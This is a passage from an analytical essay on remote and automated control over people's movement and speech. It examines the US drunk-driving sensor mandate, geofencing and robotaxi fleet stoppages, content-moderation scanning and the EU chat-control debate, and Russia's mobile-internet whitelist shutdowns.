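Section 24220 requires a sensor in the car and a response by the same car, neither of which needs a radio link. Opponents call it a "kill switch", which suggests an official turning off someone's car remotely, but the law does not require this. MADD (2026) points out that the law does not authorise remote shutdown, location tracking or access to driving data by the government or anyone else. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, also rejects the claim that the government is about to gain a switch for every vehicle, but grants that some related facts help the claim persist.

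Whatever the system is called, opponents also object that it targets every driver. Michael Cloud, a Republican congressman from Texas, says it "treats every law abiding American driver as a suspect", as Moran reported in *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision* (2026). During a House debate in January 2026, a Pennsylvania congressman quoted by ArcaMax said that "punishing everybody" for the crimes of some should be unconstitutional. A sensor that never stops sober drivers doesn't punish them, but it does test them on every journey without any reason to suspect them. Rich distinguished convicted drivers from everyone else for this reason.

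Cloud also fears that every driver will become a source of data. MADD replies that the law does not authorise tracking, but that does not mean the law forbids it. Many new cars already have an internet connection, and a manufacturer could use it to collect the sensor's readings or change the alcohol limit by software update unless the rule or another law prevented this. NHTSA lists privacy and cybersecurity among the matters it must settle before it can propose a rule, and MADD has offered to work with Congress on stronger privacy protection. A ban on transmitting the readings would answer much of Cloud's objection with little loss of safety, since the system can keep the car from starting without sending data to anyone.

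Congress has so far argued over whether to have a rule at all. On 22 January 2026 the House voted on an amendment by Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, to block funding for carrying out Section 24220. It failed by 164 votes to 268, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026). Carscoops reported that 57 Republicans and 211 Democrats voted against it, while four Democrats voted for it. In May, Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri proposed repealing the section. His *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri* (2026) would add a one-sentence repeal to a transport bill.

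Opponents of the rule did better in committee. In early June the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 to adopt an amendment from Cloud and two colleagues, one of them a Democrat. The amendment would block money for the rule and instead provide that the transport secretary "may study" the technology. The committee then passed the whole funding bill 34 to 27, as Bloomberg Government reported in *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch'* (2026).

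That bill has not become law. Mass Transit's *Surface Transportation programs extended to December 2026* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a stopgap on 2 September that funds the government until 11 December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A* explains that the stopgap keeps the conditions of the previous year's funding, which did not include the ban because Massie's amendment had failed. The mandate therefore stands, but the regulator has not issued a rule and, according to Fix's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), had not formally proposed one by late October. AM 590 The Answer's *Mandatory driver impairment sensors clear a funding hurdle, but are they ready?* notes that even supporters expect the decision to slip into 2027 or later. Carmakers would then have another two or three years to install the technology.

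### Commands from a distance

Some vehicles already have the remote control that the opponents fear, mostly because a company chose to install it. Lenders to people with poor credit fit cars with starter-interrupt devices, which combine a satellite tracker with an ignition switch. If the borrower misses a payment, the lender sends a signal that prevents the car from starting. The New York Times reported in 2014 that about two million American vehicles had such a device, and that one mother could not drive her feverish daughter to hospital because the lender had disabled her car.

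Like the leased car in Lazar's example, these devices secure a debt, but they show how remote commands go wrong. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued a loan servicer, USASF, alleging that it had wrongly disabled borrowers' cars at least 7,500 times. The devices may have worked perfectly each time, but they could not check whether a borrower had really missed a payment, so any mistake in the company's accounts could leave somebody without a car.

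General Motors' OnStar service can remotely slow a stolen car once the owner has reported the theft and the police have located the car. The mechanism resembles the lender's, but the owner asks for the interference and benefits from it. On Pettit's account this makes a large difference, as long as the company cannot use the same command for its own purposes.

Geofencing restricts vehicles by place. The operator draws a boundary on a digital map, and the vehicle uses its satellite position to detect the boundary, where it slows, stops or is prevented from entering. Rental scooters are the most familiar example. In November 2021 Paris had operators limit their scooters to 10 km/h in about 700 zones, including areas near schools and busy squares. This protects pedestrians from riders who would ignore a sign, and a rider who dislikes the limit can walk or cycle. But satellite positions can be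 wrong by several metres, and by more between tall buildings, so a scooter on a permitted road may suddenly lose power because the pavement beside it is restricted, which is dangerous in traffic.

For about a decade, the Chinese company DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, blocked its drones from taking off in places such as major airports unless it had unlocked them for an authorised user. In January 2025, it replaced these locks in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss, after a similar change in Europe the year before. DJI argued that responsibility should lie with the pilot, as aviation law provides, and that US authorities had other tools, such as the identification signals that drones broadcast. US law had never required the locks. DJI announced the change days after a drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles, and critics thought the timing reckless.

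DJI decided both to impose the locks and to remove them. Their removal gave more freedom to pilots who had resented asking a manufacturer for permission to fly, but it also took away a protection for people under an airport's flight path that no regulator could have kept in place. Supporters and opponents of the locks have equal reason to want a public authority to make the choice.

Governments can restrict travel without controlling vehicles, for instance with number-plate cameras, health codes on phones or travel bans on debtors. But whoever controls the vehicle can stop a journey without needing a police officer or ticket inspector to enforce the decision.

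### When a fleet stops

Robotaxis give a controller more power over a journey than any of these devices. The operator decides where the cars may go, can change the permitted area at any time, and can tell a car to pull over or take another route. In June 2025, after protesters in Los Angeles set several Waymo cars on fire, Waymo suspended service downtown. It had good reason to protect its passengers and property, but the suspension also meant that nobody could take a Waymo to or from a lawful demonstration there. The loss was small because buses, taxis and private cars were still available, but it would grow if robotaxis replaced them.

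California has since given the authorities a more direct way to achieve the same result. Under a law that applies from July 2026, emergency officials can send an operator an "emergency geofencing message", and the operator has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. This is useful at a fire, where a driverless car may not understand a firefighter's shouts. The US transport department has pressed developers on the same problem. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes it as saying that a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public". But officials could also use these messages to clear robotaxis from the streets around a march, so much depends on what counts as an emergency and whether anyone reviews the messages afterwards.

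Fleets also stop unintentionally. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at crossings and blocked traffic. The cars were designed to treat a dead light as a four-way stop, and Waymo said they had passed more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and so many requests arrived at once that staff answered too late. Waymo suspended the service and promised to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively.

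It was sensible for a car to ask call-centre staff for confirmation when one traffic light failed, but this became a hazard when hundreds failed together and many cars needed the same small group of people. Accident rates measured on ordinary days would not show this danger. Human drivers don't all wait for the same call centre, though they also cause delays and crashes when traffic lights fail.

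On 31 March 2026, about a hundred robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan, China, some of them on fast elevated routes. They belonged to Apollo Go, the service run by the technology company Baidu. There was no citywide power cut, and the police blamed a system malfunction. Some passengers were stuck for more than an hour because getting out meant stepping into moving traffic. They could not rely on another Apollo Go car to pick them up, because it might have stopped too.

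## How does screening for harmful content limit what people can say?

Most online speech passes through a company's computers. A large platform receives far more posts than its staff could read, so software checks them first. Like an alcohol sensor, the software has to identify, decide and enforce, but it has to assess pictures and words, whose meaning can depend on who posts them and why.

Suppose someone uploads a photo with a caption. The platform first compares the photo with lists of images already judged illegal. The lists contain hashes, short strings of digits that a program calculates from each image to serve as its fingerprint. The simplest kind matches only an exact copy of the file, so changing a single pixel defeats it. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool in use for over 15 years, gives similar pictures similar hashes, so it can also recognise a resized copy.

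A new photo is not on any list of known harmful images, so the platform needs a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples and scores how likely a post is to break a rule. The platform sets the score at which it will act. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) explains that a threshold that produces fewer false positives usually misses more harmful material, and that the provider chooses the balance. The platform may immediately remove a post with a very high score. It may send a post with a middling score to a human reviewer, or leave it up but show it to fewer people.

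Users can easily miss that a platform has reduced their post's reach, because the post still looks normal to them. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) generally requires platforms to notify users whose posts they remove or show to fewer people, give reasons, and disclose any use of automation in the decision. Users then have at least six months to complain, and platforms may not rely on software alone to decide the complaint. According to the European Commission, users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions between 2024 and early 2026, and platforms reversed roughly 30% of them.

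Platforms reversed nearly 50 million of their own decisions. The 30% figure does not measure the error rate of moderation as a whole, because people who think the platform is wrong are more likely to appeal, while many others with a good case never do. A successful appeal can also come too late, for example if the platform restores an announcement of a demonstration the day after it took place.

### One list, many platforms

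Platforms share many of their hash lists. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) maintain lists of child abuse images, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, runs one for terrorist material. A small company can use such a list to recognise an abuse image without employing anyone to judge it.

Sharing a hash list also spreads mistakes. Suppose an analyst wrongly adds the hash of a lawful news photo of a bombing. Every platform that relies on the list may block the photo, whereas ten platforms judging it separately would probably not all make the same mistake. The error is also hard to spot, because a hash doesn't show what the picture contains. If the photographer wins an appeal on one platform, the others will keep blocking the photo until someone corrects the list.

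Hash matching ignores context, and how much this matters depends on what the hash list contains. An audit commissioned by NCMEC checked more than half a million listed images and videos and confirmed 99.99% of them as child sexual abuse material. There is hardly any innocent reason to post such material, so context matters little. Context matters more for terrorist material, because the same video can be posted as propaganda or as evidence of a war crime. In 2017 a YouTube classifier removed many videos that activists had collected to document the war in Syria, and hash matching can't distinguish between reasons for posting a video either.

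### Permission to scan private messages

In the EU, companies need special permission to scan private messages. A directive protects the confidentiality of communications, and since December 2020 it has covered webmail and messaging apps as well as telephone calls. Some companies were already searching messages for child abuse material, so in July 2021 the EU passed a temporary exemption that let them continue. The exemption covers known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Companies may choose whether to scan, and they can check people's messages without suspecting them of anything.

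The exemption had a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. The EU moved the date from August 2024 to April 2026. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted, by a majority of one, against automated assessment of unknown material, according to the former MEP Patrick Breyer's account in Tsai (2025), *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*. The exemption lapsed in April. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU einig bei «Chatkontrolle»* (2026) reported in July that governments had agreed to restore it, and it now runs to 3 April 2028. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) notes that encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt. The sunset clause ended the power for a few months, but by the new end date the "temporary" exemption will have been in force for more than six years.

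### What the error rates measure

The Commission must evaluate the exemption, including how often the technology makes mistakes. Its 2025 evaluation covers five companies, which calculated their error rates in different ways.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Share of hash matches that human reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored after appeal, as a share of all items acted on |
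| Yubo, a social app | 20% | 13% | Share of cases flagged as grooming in which moderators took no action |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Restrictions reversed, as a share of appeals |
| Microsoft | – | – | Too little data to calculate a rate |

Meta's error rate of 0.12% counts a mistake only if the user appealed and Meta agreed. In 2024 users appealed about 76,900 of its 1.5 million actions on EU content, and Meta restored about 1,800 items, or 2.3% of those appealed. If users who didn't appeal would have won as often as those who did, the error rate would be 2.3%. People whom Meta had wrongly flagged had more reason to appeal, so the real rate is probably between the two, if Meta judged the appeals correctly.

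The evaluation also cites an estimate that PhotoDNA wrongly matches no more than one image in 50 billion. That is a share of the harmless images it checks, while Google's 0.54% is a share of the images its tools flag, so the two figures are compatible. PhotoDNA's figure also excludes mistakes in the list, because if an analyst has listed a lawful picture, the tool is working correctly when it finds a copy.

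Classifiers that judge new images wrongly flag far more harmless items than systems that match known ones. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material, or one in 370,000. At an error rate of one in 50 billion, matching known images on that scale would most likely produce no false matches. For new images, the Commission cites a classifier from Thorn, an American child-protection organisation. It says the classifier can be set to "a 99% precision rate" and equates this with a 0.1% false positive rate. But precision is the share of flags that are correct, whereas the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that are flagged. Both figures can be true only if at least 9% of the scanned items show abuse. On Microsoft's 9.6 billion items, a 0.1% false positive rate would mean about 9.6 million wrong flags, or some 370 for every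 item Microsoft identified. Raising the classifier's threshold would reduce wrong flags but miss more new abuse.

Companies use human reviewers to catch the software's errors, so staff look at innocent people's private pictures. The reviewers make mistakes too. The New York Times reported in 2022 that a father in San Francisco had photographed his young son's infection for a doctor, and that Google's software flagged the picture. Google closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google still refused to give the account back, so he lost his email, photos and phone number.

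### Where Germany's 99,375 comes from

Critics of scanning often cite a much higher error rate. Breyer writes in *Chat control evaluation report* that, according to the German police and a former EU commissioner, "the actual error rate is far higher (50-75%)". The German part of this claim is based on police statistics, but those statistics do not measure how often a classifier is wrong.

Companies send their reports to NCMEC, which passes those concerning Germany to the federal police office, the BKA. There were 205,728 such reports in 2024, according to a joint press release from the BKA, the interior ministry and the federal commissioner against child sexual abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). Of these, 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law and 99,375, or 48%, were not. In 2023, 89,336 of 180,287 reports were relevant, so the share that was not was slightly higher, according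 to figures cited in a parliamentary question (Bundestag, 2025).

Software that works as its owner intended can still report pictures that are not criminal in Germany, because companies apply American law and their own rules. Swedish police likewise told the Commission that some reports do not describe crimes under Swedish law.

The reports also come from many places besides scanned private messages. In 2024, only 36% of NCMEC's reports concerning the EU came from chat, messaging or email services, while 41% came from social media and gaming platforms, including their built-in chats. NCMEC's figures do not separate reports that began with a classifier from those that began with a hash match or another user's complaint. It can therefore be true both that Google's reviewers confirmed over 99% of its matches and that German police found nearly half of all reports irrelevant.

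The German number still reflects a serious problem. A person whose lawful picture ends up with a foreign police force has much the same complaint whether the cause was a bad classifier or a difference between two countries' laws. Handling the reports also takes police time. heise online's *Sexual abuse* reports that the volume overwhelms BKA officers, and that they forwarded cases to state authorities only about 16,000 times in 2024. Several reports can concern the same user, so the other 90,000 relevant reports were not necessarily useless.

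### Is the scanning proportionate?

The Commission concluded that the available data "are insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether the exemption was proportionate, meaning that it had a legitimate aim, helped to achieve it, was no wider than needed and did more good than harm. It added that there were "no indications" that the exemption was disproportionate. Breyer calls this an argument from ignorance, and on this point he is right, because those who restrict a right have to justify the restriction. Companies had not even told the Commission whether they scanned in the least intrusive way.

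Missing data doesn't prove that scanning fails, though. The Commission says that thousands of children were identified and that millions of images and videos were taken out of circulation, which spares victims from having more strangers see their abuse. The figure for images is better supported than the one for children. Germany accounts for most of the identified children, with 19,344 in 2024, but its count includes cases that had nothing to do with the internet. Austria counts only children it identified through NCMEC reports, and found six that year from 18,276 reports. That is few for so many reports, but identifying those children may have stopped their abuse. The Commission argues that no numerical standard can settle how many rescues would justify the scanning.

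Better figures may come soon. Alexandersson (2026) reports in *Chat Control 2* that from 1 February 2027, companies using the exemption must publish their hits, error rates and false positives. The Commission's next evaluation is due in February 2028, two months before the exemption ends.

### Scanning on the phone

Even an accurate scanner on a company's servers can't read an end-to-end encrypted message, which only the sender and the recipient can open. Reports to NCMEC concerning the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024, and NCMEC attributes part of the wider fall in reports to encryption. Abuse itself did not necessarily fall. The inability to scan encrypted messages on servers is the strongest practical reason for client-side scanning, which checks a picture on the sender's phone before the app encrypts it.

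Apple designed such a system in 2021 for photos that people were about to upload to its cloud. The phone would compare each photo with a hidden list of hashes, and Apple would be able to examine an account's matches only after about 30 of them. Apple would accept only hashes supplied by child-protection organisations in at least two countries, to keep one government from adding its own targets. Within weeks of the announcement, outsiders extracted the matching program from Apple's software and produced two different pictures with the same hash. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

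In 2021, Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and twelve other security researchers objected that client-side scanning can be used against any kind of content. The scanner compares hashes, which are numbers computed from files, and it works equally well whether they represent images of child abuse or a banned political cartoon. Whoever controls the list of hashes can change the target without changing the program, and the phone's owner cannot tell what the hashes represent. The researchers therefore regarded this scanning as bulk interception carried out on people's own devices.

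A scanner on a server can also be given a new list, but encryption currently keeps private messages out of the company's reach. A government that wants to search them therefore has to demand a new system and probably face a public argument about it. Once the scanner is on every phone, the government only needs to have the list extended. Apple's rule about two countries would make secret additions harder, but Apple set that rule itself and could have changed it.

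Child-protection groups answer that matching known images is a narrow tool, because the company learns nothing about a picture that doesn't match. They add that every new copy violates the privacy of the people pictured. The IWF wrote in November 2025 that the technology is effective, already in use and protective of privacy, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The accuracy figures support the IWF on known images. The researchers can accept those figures, because they worry about what a government would later make an accurate scanner look for. The IWF's case is therefore strongest for services that already scan their servers, where matching requires no new access to private messages.

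### Everyone or only suspects?

In May 2022, the Commission proposed permanent rules that would have let authorities order a service to search its users' messages. The draft extended to encrypted messages, through client-side scanning (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). Opponents called it "chat control". Parliament rejected the scanning of encrypted messages in 2023. The Council, which represents national governments, took until November 2025 to agree on a position that no longer required companies to scan. Negotiators for the three institutions later provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content.

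*Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) reported in June that governments and Parliament still disagreed. Governments want to let companies scan everyone's unencrypted messages, while Parliament wants to require companies to search suspects' messages. Under Parliament's plan, a judge would have to approve each search, which could look only for known material. A German diplomatic cable of 18 November records that at least nine governments want voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming. Some others would leave out grooming, and a few want known images only.

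Rich's distinction between an interlock for convicted drivers and a sensor in every car applies here. Parliament's searches would need a finding about a particular person, whereas general scanning treats every user as a possible offender. Even when a company scans voluntarily, the sender has no say in it. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, says in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) that mass surveillance without suspicion does not become lawful because the company chooses to do it.

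Under Parliament's plan, a judge needs grounds for suspicion, but those grounds often come from a match found by general scanning. Without that scanning, an offender unknown to police might go on sharing images for years. Child-protection groups therefore want lasting rules. Murphy (2026), in *Ireland urged to push permanent EU online child sexual abuse detection rules*, reports that Ireland's Children's Rights Alliance asked the government to use its EU presidency to secure them.

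The two sides could compromise by treating the three kinds of material separately. Known-image matching makes few mistakes and reveals little about innocent users, so the argument for using it on people who are not under suspicion is fairly good. The argument is much weaker for grooming detection. Moderators at Yubo took no action in 13% of the cases its software flagged in 2024, and they had to examine users' conversations to decide that. But grooming detection might stop abuse before any picture exists, which matching cannot do, and France and Hungary have said they will not give up grooming detection.

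Parliament and EU governments have struggled to reach a compromise. After talks on 29 September, the Irish presidency of the Council said it had no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. Alexandersson reports that some governments oppose orders against specific users, while others oppose any order that leads to indiscriminate scanning. A document leaked on 1 December suggested that Ireland now wanted the rules on voluntary scanning to no longer explicitly protect encrypted messages. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning after all. Breyer (2026) reported that day in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists had signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

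Member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to consider a new negotiating mandate. Reuter reported that afternoon that important points were unresolved and that a deal at the next round, on 8 December, was far from certain. Without a deal, companies can keep scanning unencrypted messages under the temporary exemption until April 2028.

### Pressure without an order

Governments can still put pressure on companies when the decision to scan is left to them. Ken Macon, a critic whom Tsai quotes, argues that the Council's 2025 position would reward or penalise services according to whether they agreed to scan. Officials can also ask a platform to remove posts without using any legal power. Such a request may be useful, for example when a health agency points out a dangerous false cure, but a company may take it as a threat if it comes from the government that regulates it.

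The US Supreme Court considered this problem twice in 2024. In *NRA v. Vullo*, the National Rifle Association claimed that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because it supported gun rights. The regulator had allegedly told one insurer that she would overlook other violations if it cooperated. The court unanimously held that, if the claims were true, the regulator had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Officials may try to persuade a company, but they may not coerce it into punishing speech for them.

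A month later, *Murthy v. Missouri* showed how hard that rule can be to use. Two states and five social media users alleged that federal officials had pushed platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. The court ruled six to three that they had no standing to sue, because they had not shown that the officials' pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to cause them future harm. It did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. Someone whose post is removed after an official privately calls the platform may get a notice citing only the platform's own rule, and would need evidence of what the call changed before a court would hear the case.

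## What happens when a network admits only approved services?

During a mobile internet shutdown in Russia, phone networks carry traffic only to services on an approved list, often called a whitelist. A platform that screens posts, by contrast, publishes whatever its software doesn't recognise as harmful. Nasha Niva, a Belarusian news outlet, describes whitelisting as a change from "everything is allowed that is not forbidden" to "everything is forbidden except what is allowed".

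Switching from a list of blocked sites to a list of approved ones matters most for services that no official has considered. Russia's censor, Roskomnadzor, has blocked nearly 2.5 million websites, according to *How Far Will the Kremlin Take Its Internet Crackdown?* (Kolomychenko, 2025). Under that system, a new site is reachable until officials block it. With an approved list, officials can keep a new site unreachable by doing nothing, because it needs their approval first.

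### Drones with SIM cards

The authorities have regularly cut mobile internet around the country since May 2025. They say they want to hinder Ukrainian drones, which can carry SIM cards and use the mobile network to communicate or improve their navigation. By December 2025 there were about 2,000 shutdowns a month, which Kolomychenko says is more than the rest of the world combined had in 2024.

In August 2025, Russia's digital ministry and phone operators agreed on a way to keep essential services running during shutdowns, Meduza reported in *Russia prepares ‘white list’ of essential services to keep online* (2025). When a phone requests a page, filtering equipment on the network drops the request unless its destination is on the approved list. Voice calls and Wi-Fi are supposed to keep working.

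A list of approved services makes a shutdown easier to live with, but it may also make the shutdown less effective against drones. The masts have to keep transmitting, so a drone could in principle still use their signals to work out roughly where it is. Sending video to a pilot through an ordinary internet service would be harder.

### Who gets on the list

The first list, in September 2025, had 57 websites, according to Mediazona's *Behind the curtain* (2026). They included the government services portal, a state news agency, the large Russian internet companies Yandex and VK, and online marketplaces. The digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, promised "all resources needed for life" and said the ministry was choosing sites by popularity, as Interfax reported in *Russia's Digital Ministry to weekly update list of sites* (2025).

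Later additions went well beyond necessities. Meduza's *Russia adds propagandist Vladimir Solovyov's channel to 'white list'* (2026) also mentions a film-streaming service and a Russian online encyclopedia. By November 2026 the list had more than 900 services, and Shadaev said it had almost reached the limit of operators' equipment, according to Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026). Russia has more than six million companies and sole traders, so the list has about one place for every 6,700 of them.

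As of October 2026, even a popular service could join Russia's whitelist only if a federal ministry proposed it and it met the security agencies' requirements, according to CNews' *Власти разрабатывают единые понятные правила, по которым сайты попадут в «белый список»* (2026). It must also generally keep its servers in Russia and stop users from hiding their internet addresses, according to Aris's *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent* (2026). The ministry publishes no single up-to-date register. Operators also add their own partners, so a site may open on one network but not on another. After complaints from businesses, the ministry is drafting uniform rules.

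Banks also face a condition set by the FSB, Russia's security service, which ordered them in October 2025 to install equipment that would let it intercept customers' communications (The Moscow Times, *Russia’s FSB Orders Banks to Install Surveillance Systems by 2027*, 2025). Its legal argument was that people can exchange messages in banking apps. According to Mediazona, the Russian business outlet RBC reported in February 2026 that banks that had failed to comply were missing from the approved list.

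Only three banks were on the list that March. Elvira Nabiullina, the head of the central bank, called this "a serious competitive advantage" for them and asked for every licensed bank to be included (www1.ru, 2026). In November a member of parliament, Dmitry Shatunov, was surprised that Sberbank, the country's largest bank, was still not on it. But he told the radio station Говорит Москва that the bank's app had opened without trouble during shutdowns (*В Госдуме сочли удивительным отсутствие некоторых банков в белых списках*, 2026). Aris writes that when testers tried Sberbank in late July, it would not load on any of the four big networks.

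If RBC is right, the FSB used access to the list to enforce an unrelated demand, since intercepting bank customers' messages does nothing to keep a drone from using a phone mast. The digital ministry reportedly did something similar in March 2026, when it told more than twenty large internet companies to turn away customers who use virtual private networks (VPNs), which can get around blocks. Companies that refused risked losing their place on the list. This threat grows stronger as shutdowns become more common, because an unlisted company then loses its mobile customers more of the time.

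### From the regions to central Moscow

Many early shutdowns happened far from the fighting. Ulyanovsk, a region that doesn't border Ukraine, announced in 2025 that some of its districts would have no mobile internet until the war ended. By December, 57 regions were using approved lists.

In February 2026 parliament gave the FSB a clear legal power to order internet shutdowns. *State Duma Passes Bill Giving FSB Authority to Shut Down Internet* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that the lower house passed the bill on 17 February with 393 votes in favour. Putin signed it three days later. *Putin signs law enabling FSB to order individual internet and mobile disconnections* (Bandouil, 2026) reports that the law also lets the FSB cut off individuals, including their home internet, and frees operators from liability for obeying. Supporters had presented the bill as protection against security threats,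 but lawmakers removed the wording that made such threats a condition for using the power. They also changed FSB "requests" to "demands" and left the details to presidential decree. On Pettit's account this is close to a textbook case of domination, since the FSB can interfere at will and customers cannot sue the operator that carries out its order.

Large parts of central Moscow lost mobile internet in March. Mediazona says the outage lasted nearly three weeks, while *Moscow faces internet disruptions as foreign leaders gather for summits* (Antoniuk, 2026) says nearly one week. They may have measured the outage differently, because service varied between neighbourhoods. *In Moscow, a Week of Mobile Internet Shutdowns* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that one resident said even the approved services had stopped working, and that another could not make a call or send a text.

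CNews reported in *Вместо миллиарда сайтов доступны несколько десятков* (2026) that more than 60% of mobile internet sessions nationwide were restricted in the first half of 2026. Aris cites a network-monitoring company's regional figures for July, when only about 12% of sessions were unrestricted in the border regions of Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod, compared with about 49% in and around Moscow. Aris calls the regime permanent. The figures don't fully support that, because the situation in Moscow had improved slightly since January, but in much of the country an unrestricted connection had become the exception.

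Kolomychenko had thought this unlikely in December 2025, partly because filtering equipment could not handle a list long enough to keep the whole economy running. Shadaev's remark about the technical limit suggests that Kolomychenko was right about the equipment. But the authorities went ahead with a short list and left businesses that were not on it without mobile customers.

Restrictions on mobile service in the Moscow region also coincided with the September 2026 parliamentary elections. The state's online voting platform had been on the list from the start, so people on a restricted connection could vote but could not open an unlisted news site. In October the digital ministry announced three days of restrictions in central Moscow for two international summits.

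### What the orders say about motives

The February law and the ministry's October announcement are public, but the evidence on who ordered the March outage is weaker. The Bell, an independent Russian outlet, reported that an FSB department had given operators lists of masts to switch off, but it relied partly on unnamed government sources.

Analysts disagree about why the authorities do this. The Polish research centre OSW argues in *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026) that security is largely a pretext for isolating Russians from independent information and making protests harder to organise. Some Russian internet-freedom advocates think instead that regional officials want to show the Kremlin they are doing something about drones.

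The timing of the shutdowns fits both explanations. A government may fear protest during an election or a summit, but both are also tempting targets for attack, and Ukraine launched a large attack on the Moscow region over the election weekend. The conditions reportedly imposed on banks and VPN users are better evidence for OSW's view, because the threat of drones doesn't explain them. But officials may have started the shutdowns to stop drones and found other uses for the list later.

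### Do the shutdowns make people safer?

Critics accept part of the official argument. Sarkis Darbinyan, a Russian internet lawyer, says that cutting mobile internet "certainly reduces the number of attacks to some extent" (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt warnings about incoming drone attacks*). But drones can also navigate by satellite and communicate by radio, and he says that attacks have increased despite the shutdowns.

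The increase doesn't prove that the shutdowns fail, since Ukraine may have launched more drones, and more of them might have hit their targets without the shutdowns. A fair test would compare similar attacks on places with and without mobile internet. Neither the official argument nor Darbinyan's reply includes such a comparison.

Shutdowns can also stop people from learning that an attack is coming. Many Russians rely on Telegram channels or phone apps for warnings. The emergencies ministry's app and the state-backed messenger Max are both on the approved list, but Darbinyan says their alerts may not arrive because they pass through Google servers that aren't on it. Text messages should be more reliable, as they don't need mobile data. But in Cheboksary in September, residents lost ordinary phone service too, and some received no alerts while others got the same alert dozens of times.

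A drone attack on a factory in Izhevsk in 2025 killed three people and injured 35. No siren had sounded, and residents could not open the warnings on Telegram. The digital-rights project Na Svyazi said that a timely warning could have saved the victims. Novaya Gazeta Europe, an independent newspaper, estimated that at least 36 civilians died in the summer of 2026 in strikes for which the authorities sounded no sirens. Officials chose to leave the sirens off, so the shutdowns cannot be blamed for all these deaths. But a shutdown makes that choice more dangerous, because it removes the warning people might otherwise have received by phone.

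Officials could keep the shutdowns and still fix much of this by sounding sirens and putting the alert servers on the approved list. They also have narrower ways to keep drones off the network. Russia already blocks mobile internet for 24 hours on foreign SIM cards that connect to a Russian network and on Russian ones returning from abroad, so a drone that crosses the border should lose its connection. The government also plans a database of approved devices to keep unknown ones off the network. In spring 2026 the head of the operator VimpelCom proposed full access for any customer an operator could confidently identify as human.

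None of these would work in every case. For example, a drone launched inside Russia with a local SIM card would escape the 24-hour block. But each would affect far fewer people than a shutdown, and a government that cared about proportionality would have to explain why they were not enough.

### What the shutdowns cost

Mikhail Klimarev's Internet Protection Society, a Russian campaign group, estimated that mobile outages cost Moscow 4.8 billion roubles ($60 million) a day at their peak. By April, when the outages had become intermittent, Klimarev put the loss at about 1 billion roubles a day (Garvey, 2026, *Moscow's Mobile Internet Is Back. But for How Long?*). OSW also cites preliminary estimates of around 1 billion roubles a day for Moscow businesses, but thinks the true cost may be several times higher because companies have to pay to adapt. It says small and medium-sized firms suffer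 most.

Much of the disruption came from ordinary devices that need mobile data. Card terminals stopped working, and a teenager in Bryansk told Mediazona that most shops there no longer took cards. Taxi drivers gathered near open Wi-Fi hotspots because they could not receive orders elsewhere. A man in Krasnodar whose phone lost its connection after a gym session had to walk through the night until he found a relative who could call him a taxi. Some Moscow lifts went out of service because their emergency buttons use the mobile network. People also wrote to Klimarev that they could no longer work remotely.

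People and institutions have started to prepare for outages. State bodies bought three times as many landline phones in the first eight months of 2026, according to Euronews' *Russia’s internet shutdowns push state firms back to landline phones* (2026), and the head of the telecoms company Rostelecom advised Russians to keep one at home "like a fire extinguisher".

### Would an approved list work better elsewhere?

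Some of these problems would arise in any country. Whoever writes an approved list has to predict what people will need, including the hidden services that the listed ones depend on. The Google servers that carry emergency alerts, for example, are easy to overlook. Listed companies also gain an advantage over competitors, even if the selection is honest.

The list is also hard to enforce. Many websites share servers, so a filter that admits a listed site may let in others at the same address. The FSB complained that VPNs and banned material were getting through this way. In August 2026 the ministry told hosting companies to move listed sites to separate blocks of addresses, according to The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026). Any government that wanted an effective list would face the same pressure to separate approved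 services from the rest of the internet.

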